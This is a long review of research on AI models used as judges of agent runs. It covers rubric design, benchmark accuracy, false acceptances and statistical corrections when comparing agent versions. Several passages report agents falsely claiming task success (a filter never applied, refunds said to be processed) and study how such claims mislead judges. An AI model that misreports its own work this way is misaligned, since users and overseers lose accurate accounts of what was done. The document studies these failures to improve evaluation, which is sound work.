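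A judge given a narrow question can still answer a different one. In one case, a coding agent's hidden instructions tell it never to reveal passwords or keys and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a payment key, the agent refuses but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The rubric item asks whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, and the correct answer is no. The judge answers yes because the agent refused to reveal the key.

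Of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding runs (89.4%). Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% when measured against the final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as a single person. These results apply to clear items, because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original items as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A developer who writes a rubric in a hurry will probably include more items like the ones they removed.

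Peng and colleagues read the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, and some added conditions that the item did not contain. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding runs and too lenient on research reports. The errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding runs, so a second model could catch many of the first one's errors.

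Telling a judge to be strict had opposite effects on different models. On a sample of the coding items, an instruction to accept only explicit and complete fulfilment raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A developer who switches models should therefore test the wording again.

Checking items separately uses far more input tokens because the judge has to read the run again for each one. Ten items on an average coding run take about 494,000 input tokens, compared with about 50,000 if all ten share a call. Sharing a call had little effect on accuracy on research reports. On coding runs, every model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. Taking a majority vote of three to five verdicts helped more on coding runs than on reports.

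### General rubrics and reference answers

Peng and colleagues used items written for a particular task. A general rubric applies the same questions to every task, which saves work but gives the judge no information about the right answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rubric on 3,808 workflows, each with an easy, a medium and a hard wording of the user's request. Five models planned the tool calls for each request, and six judges scored every plan on four questions: whether the model chose the right tools, gave them the right kinds of arguments, called them in the right order and covered the whole request. The judges read plans, not finished runs, so they had no tool results to consult.

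The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each question. A program calculates a reference score between 0 and 1 by comparing the plan with a stored correct one. If the judge gives *v* and the program gives *p*, their match is 1 − |*p* − *v*|, and alignment is the average match. Alignment is more lenient than accuracy because it gives partial credit when the two scores differ. If the program gives 0.75 and the judge gives 1, for example, the match is 0.75.

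In Verma and colleagues' tests on hard requests, without the stored plan in the prompt, the six judges stayed within 4.3 points of each other on any one model's plans, but their average alignment varied with the model that wrote the plans. It was 84.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, 70.6% for the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, and between 77% and 82% for the other three models. The paper reports that all six judges converged on 77% to 82% regardless of their size, but the averages for two of the five models' plans fall outside that range.

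Part of this ceiling comes from the prompt's instruction to give full marks by default. A judge that always gives 1 has an alignment equal to the plans' average reference score. The judges also agreed with each other more often without the stored plan (92.6% of scores) than with it (79.1%), which would be expected if most of them were giving full marks. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans by the two weakest models, but by at most one point on plans by the others.

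Adding the stored plan to the prompt helped some judges and hurt others. It lowered GPT-5.4's alignment by 1.5 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Verma and colleagues attribute the drops to anchoring, because these judges penalised plans that called the tools in a different but equally good order. They tested this by giving Gemini the stored plan of an unrelated task, and its alignment on medium and hard requests was the same as with the right plan. If Gemini had been comparing the plan it was judging with the stored one, it should have done far worse with the wrong plan. The result fits better with Gemini becoming stricter whenever its prompt contains a reference plan, regardless of the content.

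Verma and colleagues also compared the four-question rubric with a free-form prompt. For one pair of judge and planning model, the rubric raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. For a second pair, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but on hard requests alignment was 0.8 points higher with the free-form prompt. Two pairs are too few to predict whether a general rubric will help another judge.

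### Subgoals that build on each other

Rubric items are usually independent, but in a long computer task the agent often has to finish one part before it can start the next. It cannot put a chart into a presentation until it has made the chart. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 such tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. For each step of a run, the judge states which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress and whether it completes the subgoal.

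Asking every question separately would take one call for each combination of step and subgoal, or about 500 calls for an average run of 55 steps, not counting follow-up questions. The final design puts the whole run into one call, which can include hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could process requests of that size. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, judging one run cost about 82 cents.

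The judge matched human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% of an independent human reviewer. It was much weaker at recognising subgoals the agent could not complete, for example because a menu option did not exist. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", was 61.9% on feasibility, compared with 91.6% for the human reviewers, and 74.7% on progress, compared with 94.1%. People called the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, while the judge did so at 5.1%. Turning reasoning off raised the judge's rate to 9.7%, so reasoning made it more optimistic.

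Wang and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, and they use the human labels to determine which subgoals are feasible. If the judge also had to determine feasibility, it would often fail an agent for not completing an impossible subgoal.

### Criteria that contain the answer

Judges do best when the rubric states the right outcome. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a phone agent handles vague requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. It has to work out the restaurant from the user's history and ask for the time and the number of guests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, receives the run, a profile of the user, any details the user has not yet revealed and a list of about five pass-or-fail criteria. These inputs specify the correct restaurant, time and party size. The run succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

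On 100 runs, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of the criteria and on 97.0% of the final verdicts, with a kappa of 0.94. WebJudge, which used key points drawn from the task alone, reached only about 85% agreement, although its tasks and models were also different. The stored plans in AgentJudgeBench also contained an answer, but each showed only one of several good ways to do the task. An agent that takes a different route to a booking can still meet a criterion that names the right restaurant.

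The drawback is the work of writing the criteria. Ning and colleagues had coding agents draft the tasks, and human experts checked them in two rounds. That is practical for a benchmark of 130 tasks, but not for requests from real users, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter criteria called grading notes. Each note is a plain sentence about something the agent should do or tell the user, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." The judge checks each note in a separate call, repeats the check several times and takes the majority answer.

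### Combining the answers

A list of item verdicts still has to become one verdict on the run. Chong and colleagues first calculate progress as the share of grading notes that the judge marks as met. With *n* notes and a judge's answer *v*ⱼ of 1 or 0 for note *j*,

progress = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ

The run then counts as a success if progress reaches a threshold. A threshold of 1 requires every note, as in iPrefBench.

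Requiring every item makes small errors add up. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a met item as unmet with probability *a*, wrongly marks an unmet item as met with probability *b*, and makes its errors independently. A successful run with *n* items is accepted with probability

(1 − a)ⁿ

and a run with exactly one unmet item is accepted with probability

b(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹

With *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%, the results are as follows.

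| Items | Successful runs accepted | Runs with one unmet item accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% |
| 20 | 36% | 4% |

A long rubric makes the judge stricter, even if it judges each item just as accurately. To accept 90% of successful runs on a ten-item rubric, the judge can wrongly reject only about 1% of met items. Similarly, if a judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps and a single flag fails the run, only about a third of flawless 55-step runs will pass.

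Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy. If a run needs only nine of ten items to pass, the judge in the table accepts 91% of successful runs instead of 60%. But it also accepts 66% of the runs with one unmet item, and that item may be the payment. A lower threshold makes sense only if the items are interchangeable.

The choice of rule can also change which agent scores higher. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7%. But Opus completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for Sol.

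In practice, errors are not independent, and the results can be much better than the table suggests. In iPrefBench, agreement was 95.7% per criterion, with five criteria per task. If the errors were independent, only about 80% of runs would have no wrong answers, yet 97.0% of the final verdicts were right. A judge that misreads a run may get several criteria wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer runs. A judge can also miss one of two failed criteria and still correctly reject the run. The agents in iPrefBench succeeded on less than half of the tasks, so many runs may have failed more than one criterion. A stronger agent fails fewer criteria per run and has more complete successes, where wrongly rejecting even one criterion makes the final verdict wrong.

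A developer can recover some of the successful runs that the judge rejects by having people review the runs that fail on only one item. With ten items and the error rates in the table, the judge rejects 40% of successful runs. The review would recover most of these, since 32% of all successful runs fail on only one item.

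## How verdicts compare with expert labels, and where they fail

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, compares judges' verdicts with labels from experts who have read the whole run. It contains 1,302 runs on 351 web tasks from five existing benchmarks: WebArena, AssistantBench, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and WorkArena++. VisualWebArena requires the agent to understand images. WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for company workflows, and the WorkArena++ tasks combine several subtasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Llama has no VisualWebArena runs because it cannot read images.

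For each run, an expert answered three questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped through actions without making progress. The experts could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. A second expert labelled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, so the 89.3% agreement on success applies only to that agent and benchmark. Li counts 84 of these runs in the test set. With so few runs, the true agreement rate could be from about 81% to 94%.

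### Lenient judges and strict rules

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers on a test set of 1,106 runs, 295 of which succeeded. None of the judges reached an overall precision of 70%. The last column below shows how many successes each method would report for every 100 real ones.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Reported successes per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
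| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, text of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 110 |
| Pan and colleagues' design, captions | 67.7% | 71.9% | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

The last column is recall divided by precision. Both have the number of accepted successes as their numerator, so the ratio equals the number of accepted runs divided by the number of successful runs. Recall was higher than precision for all 12 judges, so they all overstated the overall success rate, while the checkers understated it by a third.

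The GPT-4o judge and the checkers had almost the same accuracy, at 85.9% and 85.4%. But the judge wrongly accepted 106 runs and wrongly rejected 50, while the checkers wrongly accepted 32 and wrongly rejected 130.

The results also vary between benchmarks. The counts and the shares of accepted failures below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Successful runs | GPT-4o judge, precision | GPT-4o judge, recall | Failures it accepted | Checkers, precision | Checkers, recall |
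|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 8 of 108 | 77.8% | 87.5% | 2% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 79 of 276 | 63.0% | 86.1% | 20% | 85.2% | 58.2% |
| WebArena | 119 of 310 | 70.2% | 89.1% | 24% | 79.0% | 53.8% |
| WorkArena | 37 of 64 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 7% | 100% | 91.9% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 of 348 | 63.0% | 55.8% | 6% | 83.3% | 38.5% |

The judge accepted a similar share of failed runs on WorkArena and WorkArena++, but its precision was far higher on WorkArena, where agents succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with 15% on WorkArena++. It also missed almost half of the successes on WorkArena++. Of its 106 false acceptances, 85 were on WebArena and VisualWebArena. On WebArena, it matched the expert label for 81% of runs, compared with 89% agreement among the experts.

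The checkers were stricter on some benchmarks than on others. On WorkArena, they accepted no failed runs and missed only three successes. On WebArena, they missed nearly half of the successes and gave the Qwen agent a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent (29.5% to 25.6%), although the experts ranked GPT-4o higher (42.3% to 33.3%). The GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen higher (52.6% to 50.0%).

### Side effects and loops

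An agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user wanted one has caused a side effect, whether or not it also completes the task. The experts found possible side effects in 72 of the 1,106 runs. The GPT-4o judge flagged about 860 runs, including 66 of those 72, so its precision was 7.7%. Its F1 was 14.2%, barely above the 12.2% from flagging every run. The best judge's F1 was 21.4%.

Loops were much easier to detect than side effects. The experts found loops in 584 runs. The GPT-4o judge detected them with an F1 of 87.9%, compared with 69% for flagging every run. A plausible reason is that a loop appears in the action list as repeated entries, while finding a side effect requires the judge to work out what an action changed and whether the user would have wanted the change.

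### Newer judges on the same runs

In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* compared newer judges on 292 runs from the same test set, covering WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena. Each judge received the goal, the address of each page, the agent's actions, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and a shortened text version of the final page, but no screenshots.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it reports (experts: 32%) | AUROC | Side effects, F1 | Loops, F1 |
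|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 12% | 0.874 | 34.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 26% | 0.907 | 29.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 25% | 0.918 | 26.7% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 19% | 0.933 | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 77.4% | 70.7% | 29% | 0.921 | 22.9% | 86.7% |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 42% | 0.887 | None flagged | 84.9% |

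The first four judges are generative models, and the last two are decision models, which return probabilities without writing text. All four generative judges exceeded 70% precision, but they now understate the success rate instead of overstating it. The cause is unclear because the models, the prompt and the input all changed. The lack of screenshots probably doesn't fully explain the shift, since the lenient GPT-4o judge from 2025 also read the final page as text.

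The low recall may be largely due to the 50% threshold. Opus 5.5 had the best AUROC but missed 46% of the successes, and a lower threshold would recover some of them. Raising Kev-4B's threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning reduced its recall from 88.0% to 29.3%. A developer with a few hundred labelled runs could therefore make a judge stricter or more lenient by adjusting the threshold, without changing the model.

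Side effects remain hard to detect. The generative judges scored an F1 of 27% to 34%, higher than any 2025 judge, but only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, so a few different verdicts would change these scores considerably.

### Four kinds of false acceptance

Lù and colleagues read the errors of a GPT-4o judge and described four common kinds, though they did not report how often each occurs.

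In the first kind of error, the judge accepts the agent's misreading of the screen as correct, as in the run where the agent opened a product in the wrong row.

In the second, the judge accepts a false claim of success. A WorkArena++ task required the agent to filter a list by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge then wrote that the agent had applied the filter.

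In the third, the judge misses a detail of the instruction, as in the run where the agent put the cereal in the cart without buying it.

A judge can misunderstand what an action does. A user asked for the shortest driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent found the time but then reported the task as infeasible instead of answering. The judge saw the driving time in the screenshot and judged the task complete, even though the agent never gave the user the answer.

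*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* divides the errors of phone-agent judges into false acceptances and false rejections. A judge may wrongly accept a run when a screen only resembles the right one, or when the agent completed only part of the task or missed a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". It may wrongly reject a run when a change leaves no visible trace, when an irreversible action, such as deleting an item, produces no confirmation on the screen, or when it applies stricter criteria than the benchmark does.

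### Does the agent's account mislead the judge?

Judges may falsely accept runs because they treat the agent's account of its own work as true. Lù and colleagues observe that judges readily agree with the agent's reasoning even when it is wrong. Their first two kinds of error fit this explanation, but the other two do not. In the cereal run, the agent never claimed to have bought anything, so the judge invented the purchase. In the driving-time run, the judge accepted the run even though the agent reported that the task was impossible.

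Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in agents' final replies misled He and colleagues' judge. Some of those errors may come from the judge's instruction to believe the reply about anything the screenshots don't show.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 customer service runs from τ²-bench by agents built on eight models. Advani used a text search to sort the 1,730 failed runs by their closing message. In 616 the agent claimed success, for example by telling the customer that a refund had gone through, and in 753 it admitted failure or handed the customer to a person. The other 361 were ambiguous. A person checked 200 of the clear cases and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

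Advani then asked five judges whether the agent had completed the task, and used AUROC to measure how well their answers separated false claims of success from true ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All of the agent's text removed | Whole run plus the task's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
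| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

These scores are low, though the comparison leaves out the failures that agents admitted, which should be easier to detect. Advani attributes the low scores to confident closing messages, but the table only weakly supports this. If the closing message were the main problem, removing it should help the judges a lot, but it raised AUROC by an average of only 0.03. With about 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04. Even when the judges saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results, they did little better than chance. They seem to have had trouble working out from the tool calls whether the task was done.

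Advani also found that judges rated failed runs as more likely to be failures when the agent admitted failing than when it falsely claimed success. This may be partly because an admission is true and useful evidence. But the pattern held for all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, including those that hid the agent's closing message, so the agent's actions in the two groups of runs must also have looked different to the judges.

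A smaller experiment gives better evidence that false claims of success affect verdicts. Advani took 50 runs in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing message as a confident claim of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. In one run, the agent had told the customer that the refund needed manual approval, and GPT-4o changed this to say that the refund was approved and processed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit statement of failure. With so few runs, the true share could be as low as 14% or as high as 39%.

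### A randomized test on code patches

Li tested the same explanation on coding agents and found no effect. For each pairing of 21 agents with 100 software issues, the judge assessed the agent's patch in three separate requests, sent in random order. One contained only the issue and the patch, one added the agent's own final message, and one added the same agent's final message from a different issue. The third request was a control to separate the effect of the message's content from the effect of a longer prompt.

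About 820 of the patches had failed their tests. The table shows how adding the agent's message changed the share of these that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Change in false acceptance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

The unrelated message made no detectable difference either. With the agent's own message, acceptance of working patches fell by less than half a point. For Gemini, the effect seemed to vary between agents, but Li made many such comparisons and treats this result as exploratory. Small average effects remain possible, but an increase of more than about four points would be hard to reconcile with any of the three intervals.

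Li compared including a message with leaving it out, whereas Advani's rewriting replaced a true admission of failure with a false claim, so the judge lost a useful clue as well as gaining a misleading one. The closest match to Li's comparison in Advani's study is between runs with and without the closing message, where the effect was also small.

The judges also had different evidence. A patch is the agent's finished product, and the judge can read all of it, so the agent's final message only describes what is already in the prompt. In a web run, that message may be the judge's only information about an order or a setting. A coding agent that mistakes a bad patch for a working one is also unlikely to report failure, so final messages may be much the same for good and bad patches. Even without a message, the judges in Li's experiment often accepted bad patches. In the main study, their median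 false acceptance rates across agents were between 40% and 66%.

The pattern is similar for chat answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* appended a self-assertion to the wrong answer in each pair, which reversed at most 5.0% of the correct verdicts by the four generative judges in the table above. Here too, the judges could read the whole answer.

The agent's account seems most likely to mislead the judge when the judge cannot check it or has been told to believe it. Giving the judge the full record does not fully solve the problem, since Mohammadi's step judge had every tool result and still missed most of the invented promises. A direct test for web agents would show a judge the same failed run ending in a false claim of success, an honest admission of failure, or no closing message, each with and without the screenshots that expose the false claim.

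### Longer runs and invalid tool calls

Advani suggests that a judge might also take the length of a run as a sign of success, based on tests with AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and music players. The judges saw only the agent's calls to the apps, in 100 failed runs where the agent had reported success and 100 where it had reported failure. The best AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37, which fell to 0.27 when it was also given the task and a reminder that calls which only read data cannot change anything.

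This is weak evidence about judging success, because all 200 runs had failed. A judge that correctly rejected every run with the same confidence would score 0.5. Also, on the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made fewer calls than those that reported failure (23 against 37 on average), while on the hardest they made more (51 against 34). Testing for length bias requires lengthening a run while keeping everything else the same, which Advani did not do.

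*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) presents a tool that makes this kind of change. The tool takes a correct run and damages a copy in one of nine ways, such as repeating steps, inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, changing or removing a tool's argument, altering a tool's result, or cutting the run off halfway. The judge then sees the original and the damaged copy in both orders and picks the better one. If the judge prefers a copy with repeated steps, it has favoured length, and if it prefers one with an invented tool, it has missed an invalid call.

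KC reports results only for text answers, using one small judge, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The judge preferred padded answers 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. These figures come from only ten original answers per language and do not show how the judge would treat padded agent runs.

The tool combines its measurements into a reliability score, which it lowers for bias. For text answers, if *v* is the share of padded answers that the judge prefers, the score includes the factor

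1 − 0.7 · max(0, 2*v* − 1)

This factor stays at 1 until *v* exceeds 50%, so a judge that picks the padded answer half the time, and therefore cannot tell which is better, receives no penalty for verbosity. The score for agent runs has the same structure, so a developer should also look at the separate measurements.

As with padded chat answers, a judge's preference between two runs doesn't show whether it would accept either one. A developer could test a judge of single runs by padding failed runs that it rejected and counting how many it then accepts. Mohammadi's runs with invented product codes already provide a similar test for invalid calls.

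## Comparing two agents with the same judge

Developers often use a judge to compare two versions of an agent before deciding whether to release the newer one. Even if the judge, its prompt and the tasks all stay the same, the judge's mistakes don't cancel out if it makes them at different rates for the two versions. Recall and false acceptance rate describe how a judge handles a particular agent's runs, so both can change when the agent changes.

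### From the true success rate to the judged one

Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks, and the judge has a recall of *R* and a false acceptance rate of *F*. The success rate that it reports, *q*, counts the successes and the failures that it accepts:

q = pR + (1 − p)F = F + (R − F)p

In papers on this subject, *R* is usually written TPR and *F* is written FPR. The difference *R* − *F* is Youden's index, *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts failed runs at the same rate as successful ones.

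Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation to correct judged scores. In one of their examples, the judge has a recall of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 30%, so *q* = 0.3 + 0.6*p*. With such a judge, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time would score 42%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 84%. The judge overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above it.

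In this example, the judge measures a true gap of 70 points as 42. When *R* and *F* are the same for both agents, *F* cancels and the judged difference is *J* times the true one. Equal error therefore shrinks the difference but preserves its direction. With *J* = 0.45, a real improvement of ten points appears as 4.5.

When the error rates differ, the judged difference has a second part. With the subscripts *o* and *n* for the old and new versions,

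qₙ − qₒ = Jₒ(pₙ − pₒ) + δ

δ = (Rₙ − Rₒ)pₙ + (Fₙ − Fₒ)(1 − pₙ)

The first part is the true difference after shrinking. The second, δ, comes entirely from the change in the judge's error rates, so it can create a difference between two equally good agents. If δ has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than the first part, the judge rates the worse agent higher. The table gives an example.

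| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 85% | 88% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 50% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 62.5% | 69.0% |

The judge measures a gain of 6.5 points that does not exist. Even if the new version were five points worse, with a true success rate of 45%, the judge would measure 67.1%, which would still look like an improvement.

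### Correcting a score with another agent's error rates

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the old version, it gives (62.5 − 40) / 45, or 50%, which is the correct rate. Correcting the new version's score requires labelled runs of that version, which a developer who has just built it may not have. Reusing the old version's error rates gives (69 − 40) / 45, or 64.4%, which increases the false gain from 6.5 points to 14.4.

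The correction reverses the shrinking by dividing by *J*ₒ, but this also divides δ by *J*ₒ. The error in the corrected comparison is therefore δ/*J*ₒ, and the correction magnifies δ more when the judge is weaker.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case involving answers to exam questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of the biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but when Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, and the entire 95% interval had Gemma behind. *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates produced an interval that included the actual difference, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, because the correction divides by *J*, and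 dividing by a number near zero also magnifies random error.

Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* is the same for both models before sharing a correction, but warns that this check is not enough. If recall and false acceptance both rise by ten points, *J* stays the same, but the judged success rate rises by ten points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost tied and the measured difference in *J* could have been due to chance, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

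### Thirty-five coding agents

Li's study of coding agents gives the most detailed evidence so far on how much judges' error rates vary between real agents. It covers 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that all use the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Three judges assessed each submission's patches for 250 issues, and the benchmark's tests supplied the reference labels. Li had planned to use a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but the provider stopped returning its verdicts partway through. The judges saw only the repository name, the issue and the patch, so the results may not hold for judges that read whole runs.

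| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range over agents | Median share of working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Agents fail on different issues, and bad patches are harder to recognize on some issues than on others, so part of this range could come from which issues each agent failed. To control for this, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The judges still accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this adjusted measure of false acceptance averaged 0.82 over the three judges. The stronger half of the agents scored 21 to 26 points higher on the measure than the weaker half. Recall also rose with ability, but more slowly,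 so the judges were worse at telling the stronger agents' good patches from their bad ones.

Li repeated the test with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different coding agent, and found an average correlation of 0.94. Li designed this follow-up after seeing the first result. It used the same 250 issues, so it extends the finding to another agent program but not to new tasks. Both results are also observational. No experiment changed ability alone, and the agents also differ in their underlying models, settings and release dates.

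It is not known why judges accept a larger share of strong agents' failures. One possible explanation is that these failures are near misses that look like solutions. If so, judges should accept more failures on tasks that other agents solved. In AgentRewardBench's web runs, judges accepted 23% to 26% of failures on tasks that at least one other agent had solved, and 12% on tasks that none had. But on the coding issues, judges accepted fewer failed patches for issues that many other agents had solved. Faulty tests don't seem to be the explanation. When GPT-5.5 re-examined failed patches that most judges had accepted, it disputed the test result about as often for weak agents as for strong ones. Adding the agent's closing message to the prompt didn't raise false acceptance either.

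### Twenty upgrades

Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges gave 60 comparisons, and Li detected a component caused by unequal error in 32 of them. Li also simulated judges with equal error by shuffling each judge's verdicts among patches that addressed the same issue and had the same test result. About 1% of the simulated comparisons met the same criterion for detection.

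Unequal error and shrinking partly offset each other. According to the tests, most of the new versions were better, by about six points on average. Shrinking lowered the judged gain by about 4.0 points and unequal error raised it by 6.8, so the judges overstated the gain by 2.8 points on average. The average absolute error of a comparison was 3.8 points, and the largest was 11.6. Half of the true differences were smaller than five points.

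In one pair, the newer version ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning effort and a newer release of the agent program. The success rate measured by the tests changed by −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +4.4. It rose by 8.0 points when GPT-5 mini was the judge and by 9.6 when GPT-6 Sol was, and both intervals excluded zero. A developer relying on either judge would have concluded that the newer version was better, which the tests don't support.

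If a developer releases a new version only when the interval for its gain lies above zero, using a judge instead of the tests would have changed the decision in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge's interval was above zero but the tests' interval was not, although the tests' estimate was still positive in six of the eight. In the other three, the judge missed a real improvement. No judge confidently preferred a version that was significantly worse.

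The simulated judges with equal error disagreed with the tests more often than the real judges did, in about 33% of comparisons, because equal error shrinks the measured differences between agents and makes many real improvements too small to detect. The real judges' unequal error happened to favour the stronger agents here, so more of the real improvements remained detectable. Unequal error therefore did not cause more wrong decisions overall than equal error would have, but it did make some gains look more certain than they were. The real judges also ranked all 35 agents fairly well, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 (1 would mean the same order as the tests).

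Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and in 35% of cases the corrected success rate fell below 0% or above 100%, so Li set it to 0% or 100%. The judges' median *J* on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied δ by roughly three to five. Noise in the estimated rates would add some error even if the judge's error rates were equal for both versions, but in the simulations the correction raised the average error by a factor of only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. For Claude Opus 5.5, on the patches it had judged before the outage, the average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

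### A nine-point gap reversed

The clearest reversal in Li's study is on τ-bench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 108 retail tasks four times. According to the final database, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. Three judges also scored Claude higher, by 11.3 to 21.1 points, but the judge GPT-6 Sol reversed the order and put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

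Much of the reversal seems to come from τ-bench's rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The database check doesn't test for this, but Li told the judges that a successful agent must follow the policy. Claude broke the rule in every conversation, about seven times in each successful retail one. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, usually only once.

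Across the retail and airline tasks, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 31.7% of them. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's without citing the rule in any of them. Based on the published counts, the judge recognized about 10% of Claude's successes and 32% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted the conversations in which it cited the rule, its recall for Claude would have been about 39%, higher than its recall for GPT-4o.

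The judge's stricter standard distorted the comparison because it penalized a behavior that was more common in Claude than in GPT-4o. The judge's error rates on GPT-4o's conversations could not have corrected Claude's score, since GPT-4o seldom behaved this way.

### Wide gaps and close ones

In the formula for the judged difference, the true difference between two agents dominates when it is large, and δ dominates when it is small. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) report results in *GAUGE* that fit this pattern. They had language models play customers with different temperaments in τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, and tested 25 agent configurations built on 14 models from six companies. A judge that saw the task and every tool call scored each conversation from 1 to 7, and they used the benchmark's reward as the reference.

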